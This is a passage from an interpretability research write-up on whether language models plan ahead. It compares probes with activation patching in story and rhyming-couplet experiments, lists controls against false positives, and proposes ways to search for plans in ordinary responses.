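Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between what probes can predict and what the model uses when they repeated part of Dong and colleagues' experiment on stories. They trained probes only on states at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the probes predicted the upcoming animal about equally well at every layer except the first, so states from within the response may have contributed to the late peak that Dong and colleagues reported.

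They then replaced the states at that position, at all layers, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the new animal, and most kept the original one. The decodable signal at the end of the prompt evidently had little effect on which animal the story used. However, the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so the result does not rule out a representation of the animal at other positions.

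If a patch changes the rhyme, the state at that layer and position can influence the output. At the word "fright", this is weak evidence of a plan. In the lowest layers, the patch is nearly the same as typing "fear" instead, and an improvising model would also respond to that change when choosing a rhyme. A patch at the newline is more informative because that token has no sound of its own. The model must have moved information about the rhyme there before writing the second line, and later computation must use it. But the newline may only pass on the sound of "fright". Evidence that the model has planned the line would have to come from the words leading up to the rhyme.

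When an intervention at one position has an effect, other positions may still matter, as the blocked-attention experiment on Gemma 3 27B shows. A patch at one position can also fail because other positions supplied the original rhyme.

### Layers, positions and controls for a search

Researchers looking for planning should test every layer from which information can still reach later positions, and report the last few separately because patches there have little or no chance of working. The most useful depth varies with the position and the model. Interventions at the newline in Gemma-3-27B became effective about halfway up, while steering the last word worked mostly lower down in the models that Maar and colleagues tested. Averaging over positions would have hidden the newline effect, since nearly all other positions showed none.

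Researchers should run probes and patches on the same states to see where a signal is readable but unused. They also need to patch groups of heads and positions together, because single patches can fail when several components carry the same information. The table lists controls for the most likely false positives.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Insert a state from an unrelated sentence | Any disturbance changes the rhyme |
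| Probe first lines that share the same last word | The probe only identifies that word |
| Type the new next word into the prompt without patching | The patch works only through the next word |
| Remove the first line and restore the last word of the second | The earlier words do not favour the rhyme |
| Check whether the patched text is coherent | The intervention has damaged the model |

Damage to the model is a common problem. Nainani and colleagues could not classify some of their programming tasks because suppressing a feature made the model produce nonsense. In other tasks, the supposed future token already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have represented its occurrence there.

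All these methods also require the researcher to know what to look for and where. In a couplet, the researcher knows that a rhyme is due at the end of the line and can choose a different one to insert, but a plan in an ordinary response has no fixed place or form. Nainani and colleagues suggest searching during generation for features that promote words absent from the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from an action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the model. Neither group has yet tested its proposal.
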